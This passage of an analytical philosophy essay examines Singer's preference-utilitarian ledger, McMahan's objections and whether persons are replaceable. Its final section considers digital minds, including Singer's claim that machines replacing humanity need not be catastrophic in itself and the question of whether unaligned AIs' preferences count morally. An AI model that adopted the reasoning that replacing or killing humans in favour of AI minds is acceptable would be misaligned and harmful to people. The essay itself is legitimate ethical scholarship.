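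One way to resist these rankings is to deny that we can compare a universe with no sentient beings to any other. Singer has met this objection in discussion and gives two replies. First, the people who raise it usually agree that the Hellish Universe is worse than the Nonsentient one, which is already a comparison. Second, we can imagine a series of universes with less and less sentience, ending with one that contains a single shrimp, which has a brief flash of consciousness and dies. It would be odd if we could compare that universe to the Peopled Universe, but could not make the same comparison for a universe without the shrimp.

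These replies show that an empty universe can have a place in the ranking, but they don't show that anything ranks above it. A supporter of the ledger can agree that the Hellish Universe is worse than nothing and that the shrimp's universe can be compared with the others, and still rank the Nonsentient Universe highest.

### How much satisfaction is enough?

In the 1993 edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer concluded that the ledger, as it stood, "will not do". He suggested stipulating a minimum level of satisfaction, short of complete satisfaction, that would be enough to overcome the negative entry we open by creating someone. This might be the level at which a life stops being worth living from the point of view of the person living it. Singer found the solution "a little ad hoc" but thought it might fit into a plausible version of preference utilitarianism.

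He did not say what happens above the minimum. Either satisfaction beyond it counts as a surplus, or it counts for nothing. If the surplus counts, the simplest formula is:

Entry = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ − *tW*

Here *W* is the total weight of the person's preferences and *t* is the share of it that she must satisfy to reach zero. Suppose that *t* is 80 per cent. The original figures for Ana and Ben then give these results:

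| | Satisfied weight | Weight needed for zero | Entry if surplus counts | Entry if surplus is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives | 90 | 80 | +10 | 0 |
| Ana dies | 20 | 80 | −60 | −60 |
| Each Ben | 190 | 160 | +30 | 0 |

If the surplus counts, Ben's birth is now a gain, so the objection about having children disappears. But killing Ana and creating three Bens gives +30, which is better than the +10 for sparing her. With only two Bens, the total would be zero. Persons are therefore replaceable again, at three to one in this example.

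Raising the minimum doesn't solve the problem. Killing Ana lowers the total by 70 whatever the minimum is, because it moves 70 units from satisfied to unsatisfied. Each Ben satisfies 95 per cent of his preferences. If the minimum is 90 per cent, he adds 10, so eight Bens justify the killing. If it is 95 per cent, he adds nothing, and above that his birth makes things worse. Enough Bens will therefore justify killing Ana unless the minimum is so high that creating a Ben is no longer a gain.

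With a minimum of 100 per cent, the formula is the same as the ledger. With a minimum of 50 per cent, it gives half the credit total and so ranks every outcome as the credit view does. Lowering the minimum makes it easier to justify having children because it brings the ledger closer to the credit view, on which Ben can replace Ana.

Ignoring the surplus looks more promising. Each Ben then adds zero, so no number of Bens can make up for Ana's −60, and a couple may choose whether to have a child. The killer also can't argue that Ana's death would spare her later frustrations, as long as she would satisfy at least 80 per cent of her preferences over her whole life.

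However, it leaves some people with no protection. Suppose a woman has already satisfied 85 per cent of her preferences by weight. If she lives, she will satisfy more of them, but her entry will be zero as long as she stays above the minimum. If someone kills her today, her entry is still zero, because 85 per cent is enough, and the killer doesn't have to replace her. The theory implies that it isn't wrong to thwart all her remaining preferences, including her wish to go on living, because she has done well so far.

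Singer's wording suggests a way to protect her. He introduces the minimum to deal with the entry we open by creating a being, so perhaps it applies only to decisions about whom to create. Once someone exists, every preference we leave unsatisfied would count in full. Killing the woman would then be wrong, and having a child who will reach the minimum would still be neutral.

But this version loses Singer's explanation of Parfit's case of the two women. If the minimum is the level at which life stops being worth living, both of the second woman's possible children are above it and have entries of zero, so she does nothing wrong by refusing to wait. Business As Usual would not be wrong either, since Singer assumes that people in later centuries will have lives worth living. He could get the verdicts he wants by counting the surplus above the minimum when comparing two possible people and ignoring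 it when comparing a possible person with nobody, but that would just build those verdicts into the rule.

### Life as a journey

Singer offers a second repair on the same pages. He compares the life of a self-conscious being to a journey, borrowing Shakespeare's phrase "life's uncertain voyage", which he had also used as the title of a 1987 essay. People set out with hopes and plans and put time and effort into reaching particular goals.

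Singer's example is a trek to Thyangboche Monastery, near Mount Everest. If the Nepalese government banned tourism while he was only toying with the idea, he would be a little disappointed. He would be much more disappointed if he had already arranged time off work and bought a nonrefundable ticket, and more disappointed still if the ban came when he had trekked most of the way.

Singer applies this pattern to whole lives. Deciding not to have a child is like preventing a journey from starting, which is not seriously wrong because the traveller has made no plans. As a person sets goals and works towards them, cutting the journey short becomes more wrong. Near the end, when she has done most of what she might have done or is now unlikely to do it, her death may again be less of a tragedy.

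The journey model handles several of the cases that shaped the ledger. On this view, it is wrong to conceive a miserable child because its journey would be bound to end in frustration. Parfit's two women do equally wrong because each sends out a traveller with poorer prospects than another she could have sent. We have no duty to start more journeys, but people become irreplaceable once their journeys have properly begun.

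Comparing life to a journey also avoids the argument against having children. A trekker who reaches the monastery on a cloudy day may never get the view she wanted, but her trip can still be a success. Likewise, a few unsatisfied preferences need not make a life a failure. The comparison lets us judge the life as a whole, whereas the ledger records each unsatisfied preference as a separate debit, with no credit to offset it.

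Whether the model protects Ana, though, depends on what a successful journey is worth. In his treatment of the two women, Singer assumes that a more successful journey is better than a less successful one, which raises the question of whether a successful journey is also better than none. If it is, enough new journeys might make up for interrupting Ana's. If it isn't, Singer has to explain why a traveller's prospects matter when we choose between two possible travellers but not when we choose between one and none.

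Comparing life to a journey gives us a new description of what makes a life go well, but it doesn't tell us whose lives to count. In his 1995 critique, *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable*, Persson points out that Singer states the total and prior existence views in terms of pleasure, but that we can easily translate them into terms of preferences. We can also state them in terms of journeys, counting either every successful journey or only those of people who will exist whatever we choose.

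The example also relies on disappointment, which a person killed painlessly in her sleep never feels. Singer could say that the wasted time and effort are what matter. But suppose two trekkers want equally badly to reach the monastery, and one saved for ten years to pay for her trip while the other won hers in a raffle last week. Turning the first one back might be crueller, but it is much less clear that killing her would be worse than killing the other, since both would lose the same future.

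The journey model also protects people unevenly. A five-year-old has set few goals and done little to reach them, so the model implies that her death is less bad than that of a forty-year-old man halfway through his career, which many parents would reject. A woman of eighty-five may have done everything she set out to do and still look forward to breakfast with her sister. If cutting her journey short is only a small loss, even a small value in new journeys would make her replaceable. Singer warned that the modified ledger and the journey are both metaphors that we should not take too literally.

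### Value that doesn't depend on preferences

In 2011 Singer kept the debit view of preferences but added a kind of value that does not depend on preferences. Value that does depend on preferences belongs to the particular beings who have them. Singer thinks we are referring to the preference-independent kind when we call the Peopled Universe better than the Nonsentient one.

Singer first considers whether we could manage without it. We might say we would rather live as people do in the Peopled Universe than not live at all. But his reply to Hare applies here too, since the Nonsentient Universe contains no preferences for us to satisfy. Counting merely possible people therefore goes beyond the basis on which he had built preference utilitarianism.

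Singer doesn't settle what the independent values are. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that only desirable states of consciousness are good for their own sake, and that these are pleasures. Singer mentions this view but also allows for a pluralist one that includes love, friendship, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. Kazez suggests another candidate in the comments below her post. She thinks it is good to care about who is president or what music you listen to, even if you don't get your way, and better if you do.

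An invented example shows how such values change the ranking of the three climate policies. Suppose that each future person under Sustainability has 100 units of happiness and leaves 5 units of preference unsatisfied, and that under Business As Usual the figures are 70 and 6. On the ledger alone, each person adds −5 under Sustainability and −6 under Business As Usual, so it is better to have no future people. Now suppose that 10 units of happiness offset one unit of frustration. Each person then adds a net 50 units of happiness under Sustainability and 10 under Business As Usual. With enough future generations, both policies are better than Party & Go, and Sustainability is still the better of the two.

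Leslie Francis worried that intrinsic value would give us a reason to keep adding people. Singer replied that this depends on what has intrinsic value, and gave the example of someone who thinks the greatest good is solitude in vast tracts of wilderness, and who would therefore want a small population. If pleasure were the only independent value, a universe of contented sheep might be better than the Peopled Universe. This gives Singer another reason to consider a longer list of values.

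Jan Narveson, a philosopher who bases morality on agreements between people who can reciprocate, denied in the same discussion that any value is independent of preferences. In his view, people who would prefer an empty universe have a strange preference but aren't mistaken about anything. Singer answered by comparing a world where billions of animals suffer greatly with an otherwise identical one where very few do. He wrote that people have a right to call these worlds equally good, but that this doesn't settle whether they would be wrong. He left that question to Parfit's *On What Matters*, which argues that there are moral truths of this kind.

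Singer admits that he has no argument to persuade someone who denies that the Peopled Universe is better. He also points out that our universe, unlike the Peopled Universe, may contain more misery than happiness. His reply to the antinatalist therefore covers only lives that are really good. To defend having children in the actual world, he would also have to claim that their lives will be good enough, which Benatar denies.

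### McMahan's dilemma

Singer adds the independent values so that the good things in a child's life can outweigh the preferences she will never satisfy. McMahan argues that this also makes Ana replaceable. If happiness, love and knowledge can outweigh the child's frustrated preferences, they can also outweigh Ana's. It may take a great deal of happiness to outweigh her strong wish to go on living, but the killer can supply that by creating enough successors.

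Singer could prevent this by giving preferences lexical priority, so that no amount of independent value could outweigh even the slightest frustration. No number of happy successors could then justify replacing Ana. But the child's few unsatisfied preferences would also outweigh all the happiness in her life, so having her would be wrong, as antinatalism implies. McMahan concludes that the mixed theory can avoid antinatalism or protect persons from replacement, but not both.

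As before, Ana leaves 10 units unsatisfied if she lives and 80 if she dies. Suppose that she would also have 60 more units of happiness if she lives. McMahan notes that the two kinds of value seem to add together in a case like this, although Singer doesn't say so. If one unit of frustration offsets 10 units of happiness, killing Ana is worse than letting her live by the equivalent of 760 units of happiness, 700 for the extra frustration and 60 for the lost happiness.

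Each successor would have 100 units of happiness and leave 5 units of preference unsatisfied. At the same rate, the frustration counts as 50, so each successor is worth 50. Fifteen of them would be worth 750, not quite enough to make up for killing Ana, and sixteen would be worth 800.

The number of successors depends on the rate:

| Happiness that offsets one unit of frustration | Cost of killing Ana | Value of each successor | Successors needed to justify the killing |
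|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 95 | 2 |
| 5 | 410 | 75 | 6 |
| 10 | 760 | 50 | 16 |
| 15 | 1,110 | 25 | 45 |
| 19 | 1,390 | 5 | 279 |
| 20 | 1,460 | 0 | No number is enough |

At a rate of 20 or more, creating these successors wouldn't justify killing Ana, but only because their lives would no longer be worth creating. Better successors could still justify it. At a rate of 20, a successor with 100 units of happiness and only one unit unsatisfied would be worth 80, so nineteen of them would justify killing her. To rule out every such replacement, Singer would have to set the rate so high that no realistic life would be worth starting.

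Adding more independent values makes the replaceability problem worse. Love, friendship and knowledge help explain why the Peopled Universe is better than an empty one or one full of sheep. But every good that makes a child's life more worth starting also strengthens the case for replacing Ana with a successor.

When he replied to Francis, Singer had already accepted that a much better life could justify a killing, so he would presumably give up the protection against replacement rather than conclude that no one should be born. He might add, correctly, that killing one person almost never makes room for sixteen others, so the theory would hardly ever recommend replacement as things are. But Ana's safety would then depend on how hard it is to create people, whereas Singer had hoped to show that her own preferences make her irreplaceable.

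The priority of preferences also conflicts with Singer's appeal to Parfit. McMahan imagines a choice between giving an existing person a benefit she wants and creating one person instead of another whose life would be worse by the same amount. According to Parfit, the reasons for each option are equally strong. On the mixed theory, the reason to benefit the existing person is stronger because she actually wants the benefit. Singer can still hold that the two women do equally wrong, since a three-month fetus doesn't want anything yet. But he can't accept Parfit's general claim, which he had relied on to argue for replaceability.

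### Is there a third option?

Singer might give lexical priority only to the wish to go on living. A child's happiness could then outweigh her minor disappointments, but no one's happiness could outweigh Ana's death. However, the child will die too, perhaps while she still wants to live, and her birth will then have led to a frustrated wish that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

Some people reach the end of a long life without wanting more of it, and it would be permissible to have a child who was certain to die that way. But every birth carries some risk that the child will die wanting to live longer. If nothing can outweigh a frustrated wish to live, it is hard to see how any amount of happiness could justify even a small risk of one, so it would still be wrong to have children.

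Another possibility is to limit the total value of additional happy lives. Suppose that the first successor is worth 50 and that each later one is worth nine-tenths as much as the one before. As the number of successors grows, their total value approaches 500 but never reaches it, while killing Ana is still a loss of 760. Each birth is therefore a gain, but no number of births justifies the killing. This proposal escapes McMahan's argument by denying its assumption that the values of separate lives simply add up.

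With these figures, however, fifty happy people already have more than 99 per cent of the value that any number could have. The Peopled Universe, with its billions of inhabitants, would hardly be better than a village of that size. A couple's reason to have a happy child would also depend on how many happy people there already were, though that number seems irrelevant to how good the child's life would be.

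The limit must also apply to frustration, or the old objection returns. Suppose only happiness counts for less with each birth, falling from 100 to 90 to 81, while each person's frustration still counts as 50. By the eighth birth, happiness counts as less than 48, so the child's frustration outweighs it and having that child makes things worse. But if frustration also counts for less as numbers grow, the suffering of people born into a crowded world matters less than it would in a less crowded one.

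The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan is more optimistic about Singer's position. His chapter "Singer on Killing Animals" is in a 2015 collection edited by Tatjana Višak and Robert Garner. In *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, a review of the collection, Sebo reports that Kagan thinks utilitarians should accept replaceability for "mere animals", which have no interests directed at the future. His reasons include that the total view, which treats pleasure and pain symmetrically, is more plausible overall than the alternatives, and that preference utilitarians can accept replaceability for these animals without accepting it for persons.

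It is hard to hold both claims without facing McMahan's dilemma. If satisfied and frustrated preferences also counted symmetrically for everyone who might exist, we would be back at the credit view, and Ben could replace Ana. To protect Ana, a preference utilitarian has to treat preferences differently from pleasures and then say how much pleasure outweighs a frustrated preference. If any finite amount does, enough successors could justify a killing, unless the utilitarian also limits their total value.

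Singer has not tried to solve the dilemma. In his 2025 foreword, he declines to answer his critics in detail and invites younger philosophers who sympathize with his work to do so. By then he had been a hedonistic utilitarian for more than ten years. If pleasure is the only good, a happy child's life is a gain, and the objection about having children disappears. But Ana has even less protection under the total version of hedonistic utilitarianism. With the same figures, her death removes 60 units of happiness and a single successor adds 100.

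## What else could make persons irreplaceable?

A happier successor can make up for killing Ana only on the total version of hedonistic utilitarianism. On a prior existence version, her death removes 60 units of happiness and Ben's 100 don't count, because he will exist only if someone kills her. Counting satisfied preferences instead of happiness changes the amounts, but Ben's still count only on the total version. McMahan therefore thinks Singer's move from preferences to pleasure doesn't change what Singer can consistently say about replacing persons. He suggests that Singer may have assumed, as most people do, that a hedonistic theory counts pleasure impersonally.

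Counting a good impersonally means considering only how much it adds to the value of the world. In *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, an essay for an online textbook, McMahan contrasts this with two ways of counting effects on individuals. A narrow individual-affecting theory counts only effects that make someone better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. A wide one also counts effects that are good or bad for someone without being better or worse for them. The two theories differ about creating a person, such as Ben. McMahan thinks that Ben's life can be good for him but not better for him than never existing, because if he had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. There is therefore a reason to create Ben for his own sake on a wide theory, but not on a narrow one.

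If McMahan's diagnosis is right, anyone who wants to protect Ana must either refuse to count what Ben gains or find something that outweighs it.

### Is existence a benefit?

Sebo reports that Tatjana Višak, in her chapter for the 2015 collection on killing animals, argues that replaceability follows from impersonal utilitarianism, and that utilitarians can and should adopt a person-affecting theory instead. According to Delon, critics like her hold that we should make existing animals as happy as possible, but not make as many happy animals as possible. They can accept that a happy life is good for the animal that has it, but they deny that it is better than never existing, since an animal that never exists has no welfare to compare. Delon adds that happy animals, if they could judge the matter, would prefer life to death, even if they learned that they owed their existence to a plan to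 kill them.

Višak calls her theory a "saturating-counterpart" view. Such theories pair as many individuals as possible in one outcome with individuals in the other, and pair anyone who exists in both with herself. This helps with Parfit's two women. The second woman has one child whether or not she waits, so we can pair the child she has with the healthier child she could have had, and the comparison counts against her. Ana exists in both outcomes, so we pair her with herself and find that she does worse if someone kills her. Ben is left unpaired, and his good life does not offset her loss.

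The miserable child also has no partner if the couple's alternative is to have no child. If unpaired lives count for nothing, the theory gives no reason against conceiving the child, but if they count in full, Ben's life must count in full too. Counting unpaired lives only when they are miserable gives the verdicts most people want, but it treats misery and happiness unevenly in the same way that Singer could not explain.

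Nils Holtug, whose chapter in the same collection Zuolo cites as a critique of Višak, denies the claim about comparison. In *On the value of coming into existence* (2001), he argues that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. A theory concerned only with effects on individuals could then condemn conceiving the miserable child, because existence would be worse for the child. But existence would also be better for Ben, and his benefit could be weighed against Ana's loss. The implications of such theories therefore depend on whether existence can be better for someone than non-existence, which Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) discuss in *The Value of Existence*.

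Holtug's comparison seems to require that things can be worse for a person in a world where she doesn't exist. Ingmar Persson accepts this in *Inclusive Ethics*, where he treats people who never exist as merely possible beings for whom non-existence is worse than a good life. *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* replies that his argument is invalid and has false premises, and that a repaired version still relies on highly problematic premises. This removes one defence of the comparison but doesn't show that every defence must fail.

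McMahan's wide reasons do not depend on the comparison. A miserable life is bad for the child who has it, even if never existing would not have been better for that child. By the same reasoning, Ben's life is good for him. Višak's supporters could accept this and still deny that such a good can make up for a death, a question Delon leaves open. They would then need to explain why the corresponding evil, a miserable life, is serious enough to make conceiving the child wrong.

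Even if we set aside the problem of the miserable child, the prior existence view protects Ana only from being killed for the sake of people who don't exist yet. If someone first creates Ben with a weak heart, his preferences count in the next decision, and they may favour killing her. We can use the view to object to the plan before Ben is created, but we can use the ledger to do that too.

*Against Animal Replaceability* proposes a different restriction, which counts Ben's good but denies that killing Ana produces it. On this proposal, a good can compensate for a bad act only if it is a consequence of that act, and the consequences of a sequence of acts are not consequences of each act taken alone. If a farmer kills pig A and then breeds pig B, B's pleasure is a consequence of the whole sequence, so it can't justify the killing. This would protect Ana from a killer who had to create Ben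 by a separate act. It would protect her less if a machine were set to create Ben the moment she died, because killing her would then also create Ben. A utilitarian may also ask why we should judge the acts one at a time. Someone deciding whether to carry out the whole plan is choosing between sequences, and Ben's life is a consequence of one of them.

### Singer's turn to pleasure

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek spend only three pages of *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) on replaceability from a hedonistic standpoint, and McMahan calls the discussion "brief and inconclusive". Their general account of killing is clearer. In a passage that Zuolo quotes, they consider whether self-aware beings might matter more because they are capable of greater pleasure, and reply that such beings are presumably capable of greater misery too. So the effects on other people must explain why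 killing a human is usually worse.

Zuolo concludes that this theory supports replaceability even more clearly than Singer's earlier one. Delon agrees that it makes persons replaceable, though less easily than other sentient beings, because persons have richer lives and their deaths have more side effects. Neither difference protects Ana much, because another person could have a life as rich as hers, even if a pig could not easily do so, and her death may have few side effects if nobody finds out that she was killed.

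A hedonistic utilitarian can still support a very firm rule against killing. R. M. Hare distinguished everyday moral thinking, which relies on simple rules and strong feelings, from the critical thinking we use to choose those rules. People tempted to kill tend to overestimate the benefits and their chances of keeping the killing secret, so a society does better if its members refuse even to consider killing.

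In the previous example, a successful replacement gains 40 units of happiness, because Ben's 100 exceed Ana's 60. If the killer fails to create Ben, 60 units are lost. Even if we ignore grief and fear, people who kill to replace someone therefore do more good than harm only if they succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. If most would-be killers are less reliable than that, a general prohibition has better results than letting each of them decide.

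But suppose one killer is 95 per cent reliable and knows it. Her expected gain is 35 units, so the reason for the prohibition doesn't apply to her. A utilitarian can reply that nobody should trust their own estimate. That is good advice for almost everyone, but it doesn't show that she would act wrongly if her estimate were correct.

Zuolo objects that secret exceptions might not be rare, and his objection concerns people in her position. In a 2010 article and again in the book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended esoteric morality, which allows such exceptions. Once they accept it, they can't conclude that an individual should follow a rule against killing just because it is the best rule to teach. Zuolo adds that his critique doesn't assume that moral principles have to be public, so rejecting that requirement doesn't answer it.

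Singer can answer Zuolo better on replacement than on secret killing in general, because hardly anyone can arrange for one person's death to cause another person to exist. But if creating people became easy and reliable, the rule would lose much of its justification.

### Why interests count for more

McMahan accepts that there is a reason to create Ben but argues that Ana's interest in living is normally much stronger. He uses "interest" to mean what is good for someone, whether or not she wants it. According to his essay on interests, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on how large the benefit will be and how closely she is connected psychologically to the future self who will receive it. Such connections include memories of earlier experiences, beliefs and character traits that persist, and desires that she later satisfies. McMahan counts these connections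 only if the same functioning brain sustains them.

McMahan also thinks a weak interest can survive without any of them. Bernard Williams imagined learning that a process would erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while your brain stayed conscious, and that someone would then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture. McMahan infers that merely having the same consciousness gives a being some stake in its future, though usually little stake in distant benefits.

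McMahan gives no formula, but multiplying the two factors illustrates the idea. Suppose a newborn has 1,000 units of good life ahead but a connection to that future of only 0.02, while a woman of twenty has 750 units ahead and a connection of 0.6. The newborn's interest in living then has a strength of 20, and the woman's 450. If we looked only at the good life lost, the newborn's death would be worse, and the worst time to die would be immediately after one began to exist, which McMahan finds deeply implausible.

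The strict ledger gives a teenager's later satisfactions no weight as a reason to spare him. McMahan's account avoids this fault by counting what the teenager will care about at forty, even if he doesn't want it yet, with a discount for the weaker connection between him and his older self.

McMahan uses a comparison from Parfit to show that interests have priority over reasons to create people. One option is to save a 60-year-old stranger, who will then live to 80. The other is to create someone who will live to 80 instead of someone who would die at 60. McMahan supposes that both require the same large personal sacrifice, so neither is a duty. He expects most people to think there is a stronger reason to save the stranger, because failing to do so would be worse for the stranger. Parfit's contrary judgment reflects his No-Difference View, which holds that it makes no moral difference whether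 a bad effect is worse for anyone. Someone who agrees with Parfit about this case will not accept McMahan's next step.

That step is to explain the stranger's stronger claim by his interests, not simply by the fact that he already exists. McMahan imagines a pregnant woman who injures her fetus for a minor benefit to herself, so that the child's lifetime well-being will be 1,000 instead of 1,300. Another woman has two frozen embryos and, for a similar benefit, implants the one whose lifetime well-being will be 1,000 instead of the one who would reach 1,300. The injured child grows up to have different friends, work and values, and perhaps a different spouse, than she would have had without the injury. As an adult, she may reasonably be glad to have the life she has. The injury made her life worse overall, but it did not frustrate the interests she went on to develop. McMahan concludes that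 there is no significant moral difference between the two acts, although he admits that most people think the injury is worse.

He makes one exception to the priority of interests. If we had to choose between sparing an existing person intense suffering and ensuring that the next person born is someone who would not suffer that way, he thinks our reason to help the existing person is at most somewhat stronger. His argument therefore protects Ana better against people who want to create happiness than against people who need her death to stop someone from being born into agony.

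McMahan's view also makes some human beings replaceable. He considers a fetus with an incurable condition that would make the person's life short and of low quality. Many people think the pregnant woman has a moral reason to have an abortion and conceive a healthier child instead. McMahan argues that anyone who accepts this about a fetus late in the third trimester should, to be consistent, also accept it about a less developed infant born prematurely. His claim is weaker than Singer's because he thinks that even a newborn has a slight interest in living. A better-off successor can override that interest only when the two cannot both live. Many readers will still find this implication unacceptable, and it follows directly from the account of interests that protects Ana.

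The account also doesn't protect her completely. Suppose that her remaining life contains 60 units of happiness, that she is fully connected to it, and that an interest counts twenty times as much as an equal good produced by creating someone. Killing her is then a loss equivalent to 1,200 units. One successor with 100 units would not make up for that loss, but thirteen such successors would add 1,300. McMahan says this problem is one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism.

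### A constraint against killing

McMahan therefore adds a deontological constraint, a moral rule that can make certain acts wrong even when they would have the best results. This constraint forbids killing or harming people unless they have made themselves liable to it, for instance by attacking someone. He thinks the constraint and the priority of interests together ensure that replacing a person is never permissible in practice.

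There is support for such a constraint apart from its giving the right answer about replacement. McMahan describes a man who will die within a day and will spend that day lying in bed. The man has little interest in living until tomorrow, yet killing him seems seriously wrong. McMahan explains this by the respect we owe him as an autonomous person. Neither the debit model nor an account based only on interests explains it as well, since the man has so little left to want or enjoy.

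The constraint also covers cases that have nothing to do with creating people. Under it, a surgeon may not take Ana's heart for a patient who already exists, whether or not someone created that patient to make the killing seem justified, and we may not kill you to please the millions who want you dead. Theories that only exclude merely possible people from the sum do not cover these cases.

McMahan doesn't think any constraint is absolute, so he accepts that replacing a person could be permissible in principle under extreme conditions. Some readers may think it right to kill one person to save a million, but never right to kill one person so that a million new people can exist. A constraint that sufficiently good results can override does not by itself support that distinction. To defend the distinction, they would have to add that creating people, unlike saving them, can never provide the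 kind of reason that overrides the constraint.

A constraint on killing also does not apply to letting people die. Suppose a hospital can either save Ana or spend the same money on bringing thirteen happy people into existence. If it chose the thirteen, nobody would have killed Ana, so only the priority of her interests counts in her favour, and with the figures above that priority is not enough to favour saving her. McMahan could rule out this kind of replacement by making the priority much stronger or by recognizing a separate duty to rescue.

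The strength of the constraint depends on moral status, which McMahan thinks comes in degrees and varies with psychological capacities. This lets him say that animals and newborns can be replaceable although persons are not. It also means that protection weakens gradually as capacities diminish, so a human adult with severe cognitive impairments might have less protection than other adults. Singer faced much the same difficulty when he accepted that awareness of the future comes in degrees.

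### A mixed theory without the debit model

McMahan ends his article by offering Singer a theory that is still utilitarian. It treats a satisfied preference as a positive good, but counts only preferences that exist, or will exist, whatever we choose. It counts happiness and other preference-independent goods impersonally, including those in the lives of people we might create, and gives preferences priority over these goods.

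This avoids the antinatalist half of McMahan's dilemma for Singer's 2011 theory. When a couple decide whether to have a child, the child's preferences don't count, so the few that will go unsatisfied are no reason against having her. The child's happiness counts in favour of having her, and a miserable child's suffering would count against it.

On the credit view, Ana's preferences come to +80 if she lives and −60 if someone kills her, a difference of 140. If one unit of preference is worth 10 units of happiness, killing her is as bad as losing 1,460 units of happiness, including the 60 she would have enjoyed. Fifteen successors with 100 units each would outweigh that loss. At a rate of 1,000, it would take 1,401 of them. Under Singer's theory, a rate of 20 was enough to make these same successors not worth creating, because their own frustrated preferences counted against creating them.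 In McMahan's version, however high the rate, it doesn't make having children wrong.

At any finite rate, though, enough successors would still outweigh Ana's loss, and they needn't be persons. At the rate of 10, 147 contented pigs with 10 units of happiness each would be enough. McMahan says a purely utilitarian theory of this type must allow killing an innocent person who strongly wants to live if doing so enables enough well-off individuals, or even animals, to exist. He thinks such conditions are unlikely to arise in practice.

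Singer might again try to give preferences lexical priority over happiness. In this theory, this would not make births wrong, since a possible child's preferences don't count. But an existing person's smallest preference would then outweigh everything that happens to people whose existence depends on our choice. A couple's mild wish for a baby could justify conceiving the miserable child, and our wish for cheap fuel could justify Business As Usual.

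He could limit the priority to an existing person's wish to go on living. That would protect Ana from being replaced by any number of successors while still allowing people to have children. But if risks to her life had the same priority, it would be wrong to increase her chance of dying by one in a billion to prevent a billion people from being born into lives of agony.

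## Could humans be replaced by digital persons?

On McMahan's mixed theory, enough contented pigs could outweigh Ana's death. Singer describes a similar exchange involving nearly all of humanity. He writes that unless defenders of meat eating can say why happy people are better than happy mice, their argument implies that we should eliminate almost all humans to make way for a much larger number of small happy animals.

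Singer means this as a problem for defenders of meat eating, not as a proposal. They could answer that a person's life contains goods that a mouse's life lacks, such as friendship and knowledge. But if there could be digital persons, whose minds run on computers, that answer would not rule out replacing humans with them. They too might have friends and write music, and might need far less space and energy than humans do.

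Singer (2015) also discusses replacement by machines in *Doing the Most Good* (published as *The Most Good You Can Do*). He points out that the evolution of human intelligence was bad for chimpanzees but good for humans, and concludes that replacing our species with another form of conscious intelligent life is "not in itself, impartially considered, catastrophic". Even if machines killed every living human, he adds, the loss would be a very small part of the value that Parfit and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think we would lose if all intelligent life from Earth died out. He cares most about whether the machines would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including themselves.

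In this passage, Singer compares the size of two losses without claiming that the killing would be permissible. He wrote it after turning to hedonistic utilitarianism, so it doesn't rely on the ledger. No published work seems to apply the ledger to digital persons, and the conclusions about them here are inferences from the formula, not Singer's stated views.

### Minds with designed preferences

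*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. Faster hardware could also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

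If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, a designer could give a mind preferences that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are preferences that at least fourteen stars exist and that someone press a particular red button at least once. Some philosophers would exclude such preferences as unreasonable, as they exclude the grass counter's preference for counting blades of grass. But digital minds could also want love, knowledge and achievement, and virtual reality could supply close equivalents of these at little cost.

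On the credit view, a mind that wants there to be fourteen stars, with a weight of 200, is worth +200 as soon as it exists, which is more than the 140 units lost by killing Ana. On the ledger, it adds zero. The mind is like Parfit's addict, except that it needs no daily injection, and anyone who doubts that the addict benefits should also doubt that this mind adds anything.

Designing superhumanly strong preferences is harder, because it is unclear what would make one mind's preference stronger than another's. In the standard theory of rational choice, a utility function *U* assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's choices maximize the expected number. Any function *aU* + *b*, with *a* positive, represents the same choices. Multiplying all of a digital person's numbers by 1,000 therefore leaves her choices unchanged, so we can't tell from her choices alone whether she wants to live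 1,000 times as much as Ana does.

Some methods of comparison give every agent an equal say, which mostly prevents any single mind from dominating. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a complex mind. These methods also ignore the emotions we usually use to judge how much someone wants something, and powerful agents may refuse to cooperate on such terms. Weighting preferences by bargaining power would suit the powerful, but it comes close to the view that might makes right.

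Digital minds could outweigh humans by numbers even if each counted only as much as a human. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individual with collective outweighing. They define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but rapid copying strengthens only the collective claims of digital minds. The distinction matters to anyone who refuses to add up different people's claims, but it makes little difference to the ledger or the credit view, since both are sums over everyone.

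### Do digital preferences count?

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a system can have preferences in a functional sense, whether or not it is conscious, if they are part of the best explanation of its goal-directed behaviour. According to the forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, it shouldn't matter much to preference utilitarians whether the system is conscious. An AI's satisfied preferences would then count in the total even if the AI had no conscious experience.

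Singer says that sentience is enough for a being's interests to deserve equal consideration, and his persons are conscious of themselves. A machine with plans but no experiences would therefore be neither a person nor a merely conscious being. If plans in the functional sense are enough to open a debit, there may already be debits for chess programs that lose. If they aren't, a preference utilitarian has to explain what experience adds to a preference.

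One possible answer is that rational agency requires experience. In their introduction to an interview with the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, recorded in December 2025, Qureshi and Wiblin suggest that a rational agent's beliefs probably need some justification and that conscious experience might provide it. They add that even this isn't clear, and that we could be badly mistaken about what an AI would need to matter morally.

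This uncertainty affects the two views differently. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a digital mind's preferences count, and we multiply its value by that chance. On the credit view, a mind worth +200 then has an expected value of +2, so seventy-one of them would outweigh the 140 units lost by killing Ana. Doubt about their standing only raises the number required, and software is easy to copy. On the ledger view, a perfectly satisfied mind adds zero whether or not its preferences count, so the doubt matters only if digital minds have preferences that might go unsatisfied.

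### Killing humans to make room

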